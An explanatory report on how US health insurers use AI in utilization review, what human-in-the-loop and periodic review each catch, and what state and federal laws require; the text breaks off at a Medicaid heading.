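# Human-in-the-loop and periodic review of AI in health insurance coverage decisions

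## How is AI used to decide whether care is covered?

Health insurers in the United States pay for treatment that a doctor orders only if it is medically necessary, meaning that it meets written clinical criteria as applied to the individual patient. Insurers assess this through a process called utilization review. They have automated parts of the process for years and now use artificial intelligence for more of it. Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, and Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65, are also using more artificial intelligence in utilization review.

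These tools could lead to wrongful denials, meaning refusals of care that met the coverage criteria given the patient's actual condition and history. Insurers and lawmakers rely on two checks against this. In human-in-the-loop review, a qualified person must look at a case before the tool's proposed denial takes effect. In periodic review, someone examines the tool's past outputs at set intervals. The errors each check can catch depend on what the tool does to a request and when, so it helps to follow one request from start to finish.

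### One request, from submission to appeal

Suppose a 60-year-old man is recovering from a stroke in a nursing facility. His private health plan agreed to pay for two weeks there, and his doctor now wants him to stay a third.

The facility sends the plan a request with his diagnosis, his recent therapy notes and a paragraph on why he cannot yet go home. The plan's staff will probably see little else. According to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026), insurers have no direct access to medical records and rely on summaries, which non-clinical staff at hospitals and doctors' offices often prepare. Some requests still arrive by fax. A federal rule requires many plans to open a direct electronic channel by January 1, 2027, but Heath reported in November that few of them are ready (*Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior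 authorization deadline*, 2026).

Next a person or a program compares the request with the plan's criteria. For a nursing stay, the criteria might include whether the patient still needs skilled therapy every day and whether he would be safe at home. The plan can then approve the week, ask for more documents, approve less than the doctor requested (four days instead of seven, say) or refuse. Partial and full refusals are both called adverse determinations, or denials. MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, separates clinical denials from administrative ones. A plan issues an administrative denial when the form is incomplete, the facility is outside its network or the policy excludes the service. Clinical denials are based on medical necessity, and the dispute over AI is mostly about them.

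The plan sends a notice of its decision. If it denies coverage, the man can appeal to the plan and then, because his coverage is private, to an independent reviewer. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, describes this route and notes that Medicare and Medicaid have their own appeal rules. He is already in the facility, so while the appeal runs, somebody has to pay for each day of his stay or he has to leave.

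Insurers carry out utilization review at three points. Prior authorization takes place before care and is a condition of payment, as when a plan approves the first two weeks of a stay in a facility. Concurrent review takes place during care, for example when the facility requests a third week. Retrospective review takes place after care, for instance when the facility's bill arrives and the plan doubts that every day was necessary. A mistaken denial delays treatment if it comes before care, cuts treatment short if it comes during care, and leaves someone with a bill if it comes afterwards.

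### Rules, predictions and generated text

People use "AI" loosely in this field, for software of very different kinds.

A rules-based algorithm is a flow chart of if-then statements. For example, one might approve seven more days of care if the patient had a stroke in the last sixty days, needs therapy at least five days a week, and cannot yet climb a flight of stairs. A person wrote each step, and anyone with permission to see the chart can compare it with the coverage criteria.

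A predictive model finds patterns in the records of many earlier patients and uses them to forecast something about a new one. For a stroke patient, one model might estimate that he will be ready to leave on day 17, while another might estimate the probability that a reviewer would find his third week necessary. Neither forecast settles whether he meets the coverage criteria. An estimate that is right for most people like him can still be wrong for him, and a model fitted to reviewers' past decisions picks up their mistakes along with their good judgment. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) warn that such tools can entrench an insurer's old errors because they treat its past denials as true signals of which care was appropriate.

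Generative models, the technology behind chatbots, produce text. In utilization review, they are mostly used to summarize long charts, turn free text into structured data, or draft letters. Their summaries can include information that is not in the chart.

People disagree about what counts as AI. Many of the people MACPAC interviewed wanted regulators to distinguish simple rules from machine learning, because they feared overregulating basic tools or underregulating risky ones. Advocates for patients and providers wanted a broad definition that includes both, because a faulty rule can deny care just as a faulty model can. The choice of definition also affects statistics on AI use.

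### The jobs the tools do

Most of what outsiders know about how AI is actually used in coverage decisions comes from asking those who use it. Sixteen states surveyed 93 insurers through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organization of chief state insurance regulators. NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* reports the answers. MACPAC interviewed state officials, Medicaid plans, software vendors, providers and patients' advocates.

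Before anyone judges the stroke patient's request, software may send it to a suitable reviewer. A prescription request might go to a pharmacist, and a request for a nursing stay to a rehabilitation specialist. Software may then summarise the file. One insurer in the commissioners' survey described a tool that extracts information from scanned clinical documents and displays it for a clinician, who must review and edit the output. Such a tool determines what the clinician sees first, and Mello and colleagues worry that a summary can give the reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer.

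Automatic approval is the most common way for software to decide a case by itself. It suits the work because most requests are approved anyway. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, more than 93 percent were approved from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy. The software is often a rules-based algorithm, but it can also be a predictive model. One insurer told NAIC that its vendor, Cohere, uses a model that identifies patterns connecting patients' attributes with past authorizations that clinicians reviewed. The model then estimates the probability that a new request is medically necessary and approves it if the probability passes a set threshold. MACPAC cites a vendor's report of a median automatic approval time of 29 seconds in some cases.

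Most insurers say that the tool refers requests below the threshold to a clinician, who may approve or deny them. The blog Healthcare Economist (2026) found in April that AI helped most with the simplest and least costly requests, while people still decided the complex ones. This did not necessarily mean less work for people. One provider complained that bots never tire of asking questions, so "my review queue keeps growing."

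Some tools predict what care a patient will need, including how long a stay should last or when the patient can move to a less intensive setting. This use matters most for the man in the nursing facility. A forecast of day 17 gives the plan a date after which it may start to doubt each further day, though the forecast is not itself a denial. Its accuracy also depends on the data behind it. Stanford Health Policy notes that tools that judge when a patient can leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data on the patient's support at home. If our patient lives alone on a third floor, the forecast may well not account for that.

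Finally, a tool can recommend denial, though few insurers report this use. Of the 76 that sell individual policies, 52 told NAIC that they used, planned to use or were exploring AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, and 29 had such a system in production. For denial, the numbers were 9 and 4. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), the regulators' own summary, shows a similar gap in employer plans, with 47 insurers for approval and 7 for denial in small-employer plans, and 45 and 5 in large-employer plans.

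Nearly everyone who has answered the question says that no tool issues a clinical denial alone. States and Medicaid plans that use tools to make decisions consistently told MACPAC this. One state automates administrative denials and sends the provider a message with the reason and instructions for resubmitting. Several insurers in the commissioners' survey wrote that their vendors may automate only approvals. Traditional Medicare has begun a pilot in six states called WISeR, which technology companies run, and *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* (Bair, 2026) stresses that it pairs AI with human clinical review. In many settings, the law requires a human reviewer. Many insurers also pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials of prior authorization, according to KFF. *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (Sausser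 and Rayasam, 2026) reported that some declined to sign an update of the pledge a year later.

These are the users' own accounts, and outsiders can do little to check them. They are also narrower than they may sound, because an insurer can truthfully say that its software never denies anything even when that software picks the cases that reach a clinician, writes the summary the clinician reads and predicts the discharge date.

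### How many insurers use AI

Of the 93 insurers in the commissioners' survey, 78 (84 percent) said they used AI. Mello and colleagues report that 37 percent used it for prior authorization, 44 percent for claims and 56 percent for utilization management in a broad sense. These percentages match the survey's counts only if they include insurers that expected to start within a year, as well as those that already had a system running.

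| Area | Already in production | Expected within a year | Both, as a share of 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 18 | 16 | 37% |
| Claims | 31 | 10 | 44% |
| Utilization management | 42 | 10 | 56% |

On the stricter count, 19 percent of the insurers had AI in production for prior authorization at the time. Humphreys gives 29 percent, apparently because he leaves out insurers with no plans in that area. The survey's answers are also not entirely consistent, since 18 insurers reported AI in production for prior authorization as a whole, but 29 reported it for reviewing approvals in individual policies alone. The true share was probably between a fifth and a third of these insurers, with more planning to adopt it.

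The 56 percent is an even looser measure, because "utilization management" here includes many activities unrelated to coverage. Among the 54 sellers of individual policies that used, planned or were exploring AI for utilization management, 42 named preventing hospital readmissions and 39 named wellness activities. Only 14 named concurrent review, which is the stage our stroke patient is in.

The states asked only about policies sold to individuals, employers and students, so the figures leave out Medicare and Medicaid. Their definition of AI included some ordinary statistical models but excluded software that only executes fixed rules. MACPAC counted such software as automation, and every state and managed care plan it interviewed reported using some kind of automation, most often rules-based algorithms.

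The survey is also getting old. Insurers answered it between November 2024 and January 2025 (NAIC, 2025), and use has probably grown since. In September, *Most health plans use AI but few have policies to govern it* (Rosanes, 2026) reported on a newer index, in which 60 percent of payers had employees using "shadow" AI, meaning tools their employer has not approved. If that is right, even an insurer's honest answer about its own AI use may be incomplete.

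### Accuracy and consistency

An insurer can wrongly deny care that meets the criteria or wrongly approve care that does not. A single accuracy score combines both errors, which can be badly misleading when most requests deserve approval. Suppose 900 of 1,000 requests meet the criteria, and the insurer wrongly denies 50 of them and wrongly approves 50 of the other 100. It has decided 90 percent of the requests correctly, but half of its 100 denials were wrong.

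Counting errors requires a reference standard, a judgment treated as correct, such as the verdict of independent doctors who have read the whole chart. The choice of standard matters because a decision can fit the submitted file but be wrong given the patient's actual circumstances. If the request never mentioned that the stroke patient lives alone up three flights of stairs, a reviewer could apply the criteria correctly to the file and still deny care he was entitled to.

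Consistency is a different virtue. A process is consistent when it decides like cases alike: across patients, across reviewers and over time. Two people in the same condition should get the same answer whichever nurse or doctor opens the file, and in October as in March. Software has a natural advantage here, at least when it follows fixed rules, since the same input always gives the same output. (A generative model may summarise the same chart differently on two runs.)

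A tool can be consistent and still be wrong. A patients' advocate told MACPAC that a critical coding error in one state's prior authorization algorithm led to denials of care for large numbers of people. An algorithm with such an error makes the same mistake in every case the error affects. If the criteria yield one right answer in each case, a process that always finds it will be consistent, but a process can also become more consistent by repeating one mistake more reliably.

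A tool can compare patients only on the data it has. Two stroke patients might have the same age, diagnosis and therapy scores, but one has a wife at home and the other has nobody. A model without data on home support will give them the same discharge date, even though the right coverage decision may differ if the criteria include safety at home.

### Why the reasons are hard to see

An AI model is opaque when nobody can tell why it produced an output. One cause is complexity. MACPAC explains that modern AI systems may pass their input through hundreds or even thousands of layers of analysis, and no single layer contains the kind of reason a doctor would give. A state official told MACPAC that AI could not be audited the way traditional prior authorization can. Advocates similarly complained that, beyond the outcomes themselves, they had little information on whether a tool applied the criteria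 correctly.

The other source is trade secrecy. Payers and review companies often cited intellectual property when advocates asked to examine their tools. Of the 78 insurers using AI in the commissioners' survey, 43 built their systems in-house with third-party components, and another 12 left development entirely to a third party.

Either source of opacity can occur without the other. A short if-then chart is easy to understand, but it is opaque to a patient whose insurer will not show it. Even if a developer publishes every number in a neural network, the patient's doctor still has no explanation to dispute. Secrecy is easier to fix because a regulator can order disclosure. Vendors' contracts may not be much of an obstacle, since 85 percent of insurers told the states that their contracts with third parties did not limit transparency to regulators, according to Humphreys. Patients and doctors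 have less access. Mello and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used AI, so a doctor who gets a denial often cannot tell whether a model played a part in it.

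## How does human-in-the-loop review differ from periodic review?

Human-in-the-loop review happens before a decision takes effect, while periodic review covers many decisions already made. If a stroke patient asks for a third week in a nursing facility, a plan with a human in the loop has a clinician look at his request before refusing it. Under periodic review, an auditor may look at his case months later, along with a few hundred others.

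Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose that a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution, and they call her a gate. If decisions go out by default and she can stop or change them, she is "on the loop", and they call her a switch. One way to tell the two roles apart is to imagine that she falls ill and nobody covers for her. She was a gate if the denials pile up unsent, and at best a switch if they go out as usual.

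Baum and Laux distinguish human-in-the-loop review from periodic review by whether the reviewer can stop a decision before it takes effect, however long the decision waits for review. In a periodic review, an auditor opens last quarter's files after the plan has already acted on them, so her corrections can only affect how the tool handles later requests. If a plan instead holds each day's proposed denials until five o'clock for a doctor to review in one sitting, the review is human-in-the-loop even though she works through a batch, because she can still stop any denial before it reaches a patient.

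The two checks differ on five points:

| | Human-in-the-loop review | Periodic review |
|---|---|---|
| What is examined | One request and the decision the tool proposes | Many past outputs and what came of them |
| When | Before the decision takes effect | Afterwards, at set intervals |
| Who examines it | A clinician, usually working for the insurer or its contractor | The insurer's own staff, an outside auditor or a regulator |
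| What they see | The patient's file, often with the tool's summary or recommendation | A sample of files, totals and rates, sometimes later results such as appeals |
| What they can change | The decision in this case | The tool, its settings or the instructions to staff |

The last row has exceptions. A clinician's decisions can change the tool if the tool learns from them. Mello and colleagues worry that a tool that learns from the outputs its users accept may get worse when those users fail to catch its errors. An audit can help past patients if the insurer agrees to reopen their cases.

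An auditor also depends on the records the insurer kept. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reviewing a system's overall performance requires a record of its actions, not just its predictions. If a plan's log includes a forecast of "day 17" for each stroke patient but not the date the plan stopped paying, the auditor cannot tell whether anyone lost a day of care because of the forecast.

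### What "human in the loop" can mean

People use the phrase for at least four arrangements, which protect patients to very different degrees.

In the strictest form of human-in-the-loop review, a person approves every output, favourable or not. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates this as the strongest form of control but the slowest, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high. Insurers have little reason to choose it, because they would lose the speed of automatic approval.

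Most plans therefore have a person review denials but not automatic approvals. According to MACPAC, people in the field often call this a "human-in-the-loop" policy. That use is consistent with Baum and Laux's account, in which a person can be in the loop for one decision and outside it for another. Their example is a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route. Under this policy, no person checks a wrongful automatic approval before it takes effect.

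A plan could also have someone watch the denials as they go out and pull back any that look wrong, or give a reviewer an hour to veto each one before the software sends it. A well-known scale of automation places a system that waits for approval just one level below a system that allows a limited time for a veto. Baum and Laux object that this placement obscures a difference in kind, and in insurance the objection seems right. If a reviewer is too busy to open a file, the request stays pending under an approval rule, but the denial goes out under a veto rule. Watching is also hard to do well, because vigilance declines and the watcher needs some way to tell a bad decision from an unusual one. For example, a refusal on day 17 of a stroke patient's stay would not look unusual.

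Finally, a clinician may sign a batch of denials. She is a gate because no denial goes out without her signature, but she can sign without reading anything. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which adopts Baum and Laux's scheme, does not count a gate as oversight if people pass it as a matter of routine. Mello and colleagues call this problem a "toothless human-in-the-loop".

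Companies have a reason to be vague about which kind of review they use. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that when a rule exempts systems in which a human plays a role, companies have an incentive to say that there is a human in the loop and nothing more. Some regulators have tried to prevent this vagueness by specifying what the human must do. According to the law firm Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, California's new privacy rules on automated decisions set three conditions for human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it and weigh it with other information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Regardless of how far the rules apply to insurers, these conditions are a useful test for any arrangement described as having a human in the loop.

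A reviewer could meet all three and still rely heavily on the tool. Baum and Laux ask whether she could in principle have formed the same judgment by independent means. A clinician who reads the stroke patient's chart and then looks at the software's forecast probably could. If she has read only the software's summary, her judgment comes partly from the software. Mello and colleagues want insurers to attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI-written summary of the file and a recommendation to deny. They accept that this would save less time.

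### What "periodic review" can mean

"Periodic review" is also a loose term, which can refer to audits or to continuous statistical monitoring. In an audit, someone judges a set of past cases against the coverage criteria on a fixed date. In continuous statistical monitoring, software tracks a figure such as the weekly denial rate for nursing stays and alerts someone when it changes by more than chance would explain. European medical device law has separate requirements for the two. Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* that a manufacturer must report statistically significant increases in non-serious incidents and separately write up the device's safety in periodic reports.

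Monitoring is quicker than an audit, but it mostly detects change. A denial rate can jump for a good reason, such as a new coverage rule, and it can stay flat while the tool makes the same mistake every week. If a tool has ignored patients' support at home since the plan installed it, monitoring will show no change. This limitation matters in Medicaid, where the people MACPAC interviewed said that states may notice a plan's automation only if it visibly shifts figures such as the denial rate. None of the interviewees reported developing measures of how well the tools perform. Mello and colleagues urge insurers to examine more than approval and denial rates, test for bias, and collect users' reports of invented content.

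Some periodic reviews do not assess whether denials were right. States must hire outside organisations to review their Medicaid managed care plans, including whether the plans follow prior authorization rules. But MACPAC notes that federal guidance does not require these organisations to assess whether denials were clinically appropriate. In principle, a plan could pass by sending every notice on time and following every written procedure, even if half its denials were wrong.

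Audits of doctors are also periodic and look at batches of past cases, but they check doctors' orders rather than an AI's output. Under gold-carding, an insurer exempts doctors from prior authorization if it has rarely denied their requests, then audits their orders from time to time. Sun, Alpert and Jeon, in *From Gatekeeping to Audits*, are studying whether such audits can replace prior authorization and spare doctors the paperwork. Gold-carding is already part of WISeR, the pilot in traditional Medicare. Under the *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, a doctor qualifies by submitting at least ten requests in an assessment period and having 90 percent of them approved. The exemption lasts at least a year, and the contractor may ask for records in at most ten cases a year to check that the doctor still qualifies. Contractors can set a lower threshold,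 and Virtix Health's is 80 percent, according to its *WISeR Model* page.

These audits assess a doctor's judgment by the contractor's past decisions on her requests, so they are poorly suited to finding the contractor's own mistakes. If the contractor approves eight of a doctor's ten requests and wrongly refuses the other two, her approval rate is 80 percent. Where the threshold is 90 percent, she stays under review because of the contractor's errors.

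### Three hard cases

A physician might receive a list of fifty proposed denials, with a name and a procedure code on each line, and sign at the bottom without opening a file. Journalists have reported a practice of this kind at the insurer Cigna. No denial goes out without her signature, and she may understand the software well and have full authority to overrule it. But she has not weighed its output against anything, so she fails the second of California's conditions, and human-in-the-loop review is absent. Periodic review is also absent, because the fifty cases are proposals and have no results to examine yet. If she had read each file first, human-in-the-loop review would be present, even if she then signed all the denials at once.

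A nurse might visit the stroke patient, read his whole chart and see that he will not manage the stairs at home. But her employer expects her to end his stay close to the date the software predicted, as naviHealth, a company that manages such stays for insurers, reportedly expected of its staff. She has far better information than the physician with the list, but she lacks the authority to act on it. If she really cannot depart from the date, there is no human-in-the-loop review at this stage.

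The pressure on nurses to follow the predicted date can vary. A nurse who only has to explain why she went past the date may still check the model's prediction, but if she needs a supervisor's permission, the supervisor in effect decides those cases. The plan still has a human in the loop, one step later, if it sends the proposed denial to a physician who reads the chart and is free to disagree. It has no periodic review unless someone also examines past cases, and the target would make that harder. If staff hold patients to the predicted date, the discharge records will agree with the predictions and the model will look accurate.

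In the last case, a tool approves requests by itself, and a team checks a sample of its approvals each quarter. No human is in the loop for those approvals. The quarterly check counts as periodic review if the team compares the files with the criteria and can get the tool changed. But a sample of approvals can reveal only care that the plan should not have paid for. Any wrongful denials are among the requests that the tool referred to clinicians, so an audit meant to help wrongly denied patients has to sample those requests too.

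Shojaei and colleagues describe a tool for reading prostate scans that has the same design. When it rules out significant cancer with enough confidence, its output stands as the final diagnosis. It sends the other scans to a radiologist. The unreviewed results could do the most harm, since the tool may have missed a cancer, whereas in coverage decisions the unreviewed output is usually the one the patient wanted.

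### One wrongful denial under each check

Suppose the software predicts that our stroke patient will be ready to leave on day 17, three days into the extra week that his doctor requested. It recommends paying for those three days and refusing the other four. A therapist noted on page 40 of his file that he lives alone on the third floor and cannot climb stairs, but the software's summary omits this. His actual circumstances meet the criteria for the full week, so the partial refusal would be wrongful.

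If a clinician must review the case and reads as far as page 40, she approves all seven days and the man stays. If she reads only the summary, the denial goes out, and he has to leave on day 17 or pay for the remaining days himself. Either way, the tool doesn't change. A week later it makes the same proposal for a woman who has the same therapy scores and lives alone in a fourth-floor flat, and her stay depends on how far her reviewer reads. The insurer might learn of the fault if clinicians recorded why they overruled the software and someone collected their notes, but a rule that only requires a clinician to review each denial doesn't require either.

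In periodic review, an auditor draws a sample of denied nursing stays three months later. The sample may not include the man's case, but that hardly matters for repairing the tool, because if the summaries regularly omit patients' living arrangements, other files will show the same gap. The insurer can then fix the summaries, so later patients start with a better proposal. The man gains nothing unless the insurer also goes back through its old denials. Even then, it can refund him for days he paid for, but it cannot give him the therapy he missed in October.

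In WISeR, CMS recently spotted a problem across many decisions that were each supposed to have had a clinician's review. In November, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson) reported that CMS had sent letters to four of the six contractors within months of the launch, challenging them over backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials. A clinician who sees one file at a time is badly placed to notice a pattern, even if she reads each file carefully.

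Both checks are much weaker if the therapist never wrote the note. A clinician could call the facility and ask about the man's home, but she would need a reason to suspect a problem. An auditor who compared the decision with the file would mark it as correct. She might find the error if she also had later results, such as a record that he fell on the stairs and went back to hospital. The patient is the person most likely to supply the missing fact in time, usually through an appeal.

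### Appeals as a third check

An appeal resembles human-in-the-loop review because someone examines a single case and can change the decision, and it resembles periodic review because it comes after the denial. Unlike with either of them, the patient, or someone acting for the patient, has to start an appeal. The law requires Medicaid managed care plans to have an internal system for challenging denials, according to MACPAC, but this system doesn't help patients who never file an appeal.

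Mello and colleagues report that patients appeal only a small fraction of denials, in part because they find the denial letters hard to understand. A hospital can appeal on a patient's behalf, but in an interview published by Stanford Medicine, Mello describes health systems without enough staff to appeal every case. Some of them use their own AI tools to pick out the denials they are most likely to overturn. That is a sensible use of scarce staff, but it also means that appealed denials are not a representative sample of all denials.

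In WISeR the route to an appeal is longer still. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, explains that after an unfavourable prior authorization decision, a doctor can appeal only if she performs the service anyway and submits a claim. Medicare then denies the claim, and the usual appeal rights apply to that denial. The doctor must therefore perform the procedure without knowing whether anyone will pay. She can instead resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to speak with a clinician who has expertise in the patient's condition, but this too depends on her persistence.

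A successful appeal corrects one decision but does not change the tool unless someone tracks reversals and acts on them. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a contractor earns nothing for a refusal that a successful claims appeal later overturns, and must return any payment already received. This penalty does not apply to wrongful refusals that nobody appeals. CMS says it will also audit contractors' decisions and reduce their pay for inaccurate ones, and those audits can include refusals that patients did not appeal.

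## What does the law require?

In American law, rules requiring that a person make any decision to deny coverage are far more common than rules requiring that someone review the AI tool afterwards. The rules that protect a patient depend on who pays for the care. States regulate the policies that insurers sell to individuals and to many employers. The federal government regulates Medicare and the health plans of employers that pay their workers' claims themselves, and it shares responsibility for Medicaid with the states. California was among the first states to require both human decisions and later review of the tool, and its legislators changed their minds about the human's role while developing these requirements.

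### California's SB 1120

As introduced in February 2024, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) would have added only one rule, that a licensed physician supervise an AI tool whenever it informed a decision to approve, modify or deny a request. An insurer could have complied by putting one doctor in charge of the software without having her review any patient's file, so she would not have had to act as a gate, or even a switch, in Baum and Laux's terms.

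California legislators amended the bill twice in April and twice in June. By June 20, they had replaced its provision for a supervising physician with a list of conditions for the tool and a rule about who may deny care. One of the June drafts also required the reviewer to have the same or a similar specialty as the doctor making the request, but they later removed that condition. The June drafts included reviewing and revising for accuracy, and legislators added the word "periodically" later.

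Under California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity (final text in AGORA's *California SB 1120*, 2024). Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. That person must review and consider the requesting doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history "as applicable" and the patient's individual circumstances.

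Before SB 1120, California law already provided that "no individual" without the right licence could deny care for lack of medical necessity. An insurer might have argued that this rule did not apply to software, because software is not an individual, but SB 1120 removed that argument.

The law is less clear about automatic approvals, but it does not seem to prohibit them. The sentence that allows only a professional to determine medical necessity refers back to the old rule, which covers only denials and modifications, and the new ban on tools does not mention approvals. However, if only a professional may determine medical necessity, then software arguably cannot approve a request either, and MACPAC reads the law this way.

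The insurer must have the tool "periodically reviewed and revised" to make it as accurate and reliable as possible. The review must cover how well the tool works, how the insurer uses it and what results from its outputs. State regulators must be able to inspect the tool, and they check each plan's compliance during regular on-site surveys. The insurer's written policies must describe how it uses and oversees the tool, and anyone may request these policies.

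The tool also must not base its determination "solely on a group dataset". This condition seems aimed at forecasts like the day 17 one for our stroke patient, which rest on how similar patients fared. It may achieve little by itself, because nearly every predictive model uses some facts about the patient, such as his age and therapy scores, and an insurer can therefore say that the forecast did not rest on group data alone.

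An older provision might help him more. When a California plan reviews care already under way, it may not stop the care until it has notified the treating doctor and the doctor has agreed to a suitable care plan. This protects him even if neither the reviewer nor an auditor notices that he lives up three flights of stairs.

### How other states divide

RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts seven states that passed such laws this year, which brings the total to more than a dozen. Together with MACPAC's list of laws from 2024 and 2025, it gives roughly this picture for laws on medical-necessity denials:

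| Main requirements | States |
|---|---|
| Human review of denials | Arizona, Georgia (from January 2027), Illinois, Iowa, Utah (from January 2027) |
| Human review, and inspection by the regulator | Nebraska, Texas |
| Human review and periodic review | Alabama, Colorado (from January 2027) |
| All three | California, Maryland, Washington |

Some of these laws may contain provisions that the two lists leave out. Indiana and Illinois have also passed laws on downcoding, in which an insurer pays a claim as though the doctor had provided a cheaper service. More states may follow. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) reported in July that bills were pending in Pennsylvania and Oklahoma and had died in New Hampshire and Louisiana.

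States that require human review differ in what they require. In Iowa and Nebraska, AI may not be the sole basis for a denial, and a qualified clinician must make the decision. In Georgia, a "clinical peer" must take part in the review, and AI may not supersede the peer's judgment. Utah's law seems to demand the most independence from the reviewer. According to *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026), professionals there must use independent medical judgment that AI recommendations do not dictate.

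A physician might sign a list of fifty proposed denials without opening a file. In a state that only bars AI from being the sole basis for a denial, her employer could argue that her signature shows a person also made the decision. That argument is much weaker in California, because she has not considered anyone's clinical history, and in Utah, because she has not exercised independent judgment. In either state, though, a regulator would first have to find out that she had not opened the files.

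In Texas, the wording changed a lot before a bill passed. The Texas Legislature started with a bill that barred the use of an AI algorithm as the "sole basis" of a denial. Another draft, *S.B. No. 815*, barred insurers' review agents from using an automated system even to suggest or recommend a denial. The version passed in 2025 falls between the two in strictness, barring agents from using an automated system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination".

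It is unclear whether software partly makes a denial under Texas law when it recommends one and a doctor agrees. Legislators dropped the words that plainly covered recommendations, which suggests that they meant to allow them. But a court could still decide that a doctor who adds nothing has let the software make the decision. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) interprets the law more strictly, saying that Texas insurers may use AI only for administrative support and fraud detection. The statute merely exempts those uses from the ban.

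Texas's SB 815 allows the insurance commissioner to audit and inspect an agent's use of automated systems "at any time", but does not require the commissioner to do so. It also does not require insurers to review their own tools.

### Where states require periodic review

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), in force since June, resembles California's law. Only a licensed professional may deny a prior authorization request for lack of medical necessity, and the professional must consider the same three kinds of information. The insurer must periodically review its AI's performance, use and outcomes. Unlike California's law, Washington's expressly lets algorithms approve requests.

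Washington's version of periodic review is narrower than California's in two ways. First, it covers only AI, which the law defines in terms of machine learning, whereas California's covers any "algorithm, or other software tool". If an insurer's if-then chart contained a coding error like the one a patients' advocate described to MACPAC, Washington would still require a person to review each proposed denial, but this law would not require the insurer to review the chart's performance. Second, Washington's regulators may audit the insurer's policies and procedures for using the tool, whereas California's may inspect the tool itself.

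Washington also requires larger insurers to report each year the percentage of their denials that were "aided by artificial intelligence". The first reports were due in October. The law does not define "aided", so one insurer might count every denial in which the reviewer read an AI-written summary, while another might count only those in which software recommended denial. The percentage also does not measure how many of the denials were wrong. The commissioner must publish each insurer's total requests, approvals and denials, but the law does not clearly require the commissioner to publish the percentage aided by AI.

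Maryland is the clearest about timing. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025) requires insurers to have their tools reviewed, and revised if necessary, "at least on a quarterly basis". Insurers must also state in their quarterly reports to the commissioner whether they used AI or other software in making adverse decisions. Silverboard and colleagues explain that a second law, HB 1563, lets the commissioner investigate significant increases in denials. Monitoring denial rates would miss a mistake that the tool has made from the start.

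According to Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026), insurers in Alabama may not leave coverage decisions to AI alone. They must also certify to the state each year that they periodically monitor their AI for accuracy. As Silverboard and colleagues describe it, the certificate attests that monitoring takes place, which is much less than handing over the results. Colorado's law will require periodic accuracy audits. RISE Health calls it the broadest of this year's group because it also covers pharmacy benefit managers, review companies and managed care entities.

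These laws also differ in which decisions they cover. California's applies to decisions made before, during and after care, while Washington's and Iowa's rules on AI concern prior authorization. If our stroke patient lived in Washington or Iowa, his plan might argue that its review of his third week is concurrent review, which the law doesn't cover. He could reply that it is prior authorization because the third week hasn't happened yet.

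People on Medicaid may have to wait longer for the same protection. Washington's legislators wrote that they intend to extend the state's protections to Medicaid managed care "as soon as feasible". California's conditions for AI apply to Medicaid plans only to the extent that the state obtains any necessary federal approvals.

### Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are subject to federal rules instead of state insurance law. A rule that CMS issued in 2023, effective January 2024, governs their medical-necessity decisions. Under 42 CFR 422.101(c), a plan must base each decision on the individual's circumstances. Under 42 CFR 422.566(d), a physician or other appropriate professional must review a denial for lack of medical necessity. The reviewer must have expertise "appropriate for the services at issue", as quoted by the Kansas Legislative Research Department.

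CMS explained in February 2024 how this applies to software. As MACPAC summarises the guidance, plans may use algorithms to assist with decisions, but may not deny coverage based on a prediction alone. They must look at the patient's history, his doctor's recommendations or his clinical notes. If our stroke patient were in a Medicare Advantage plan, the plan could not stop paying on day 17 just because the software had predicted he would be ready to leave.

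The guidance also forbids plans from using AI to shift coverage criteria over time or to apply internal criteria that are not public. This is relevant to drift, the gradual change in a tool's behaviour. For example, a model might learn from the denials that reviewers accept and gradually come to support nursing stays only for patients with more severe disabilities. The plan would then be applying a stricter standard than the one it published. Someone would have to compare this year's decisions with last year's to notice the change, and none of these conditions requires a plan to do that.

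CMS recommended but did not require that plans make sure their tools do not create or worsen bias. In November 2024 it proposed a binding rule requiring plans to provide services equitably whether a human or an automated system is involved. The final rule of April 2025 left this requirement out, and CMS said only that it would keep considering whether to regulate AI. Traditional Medicare is separate, and its WISeR pilot has its own rules.

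### Medicaid

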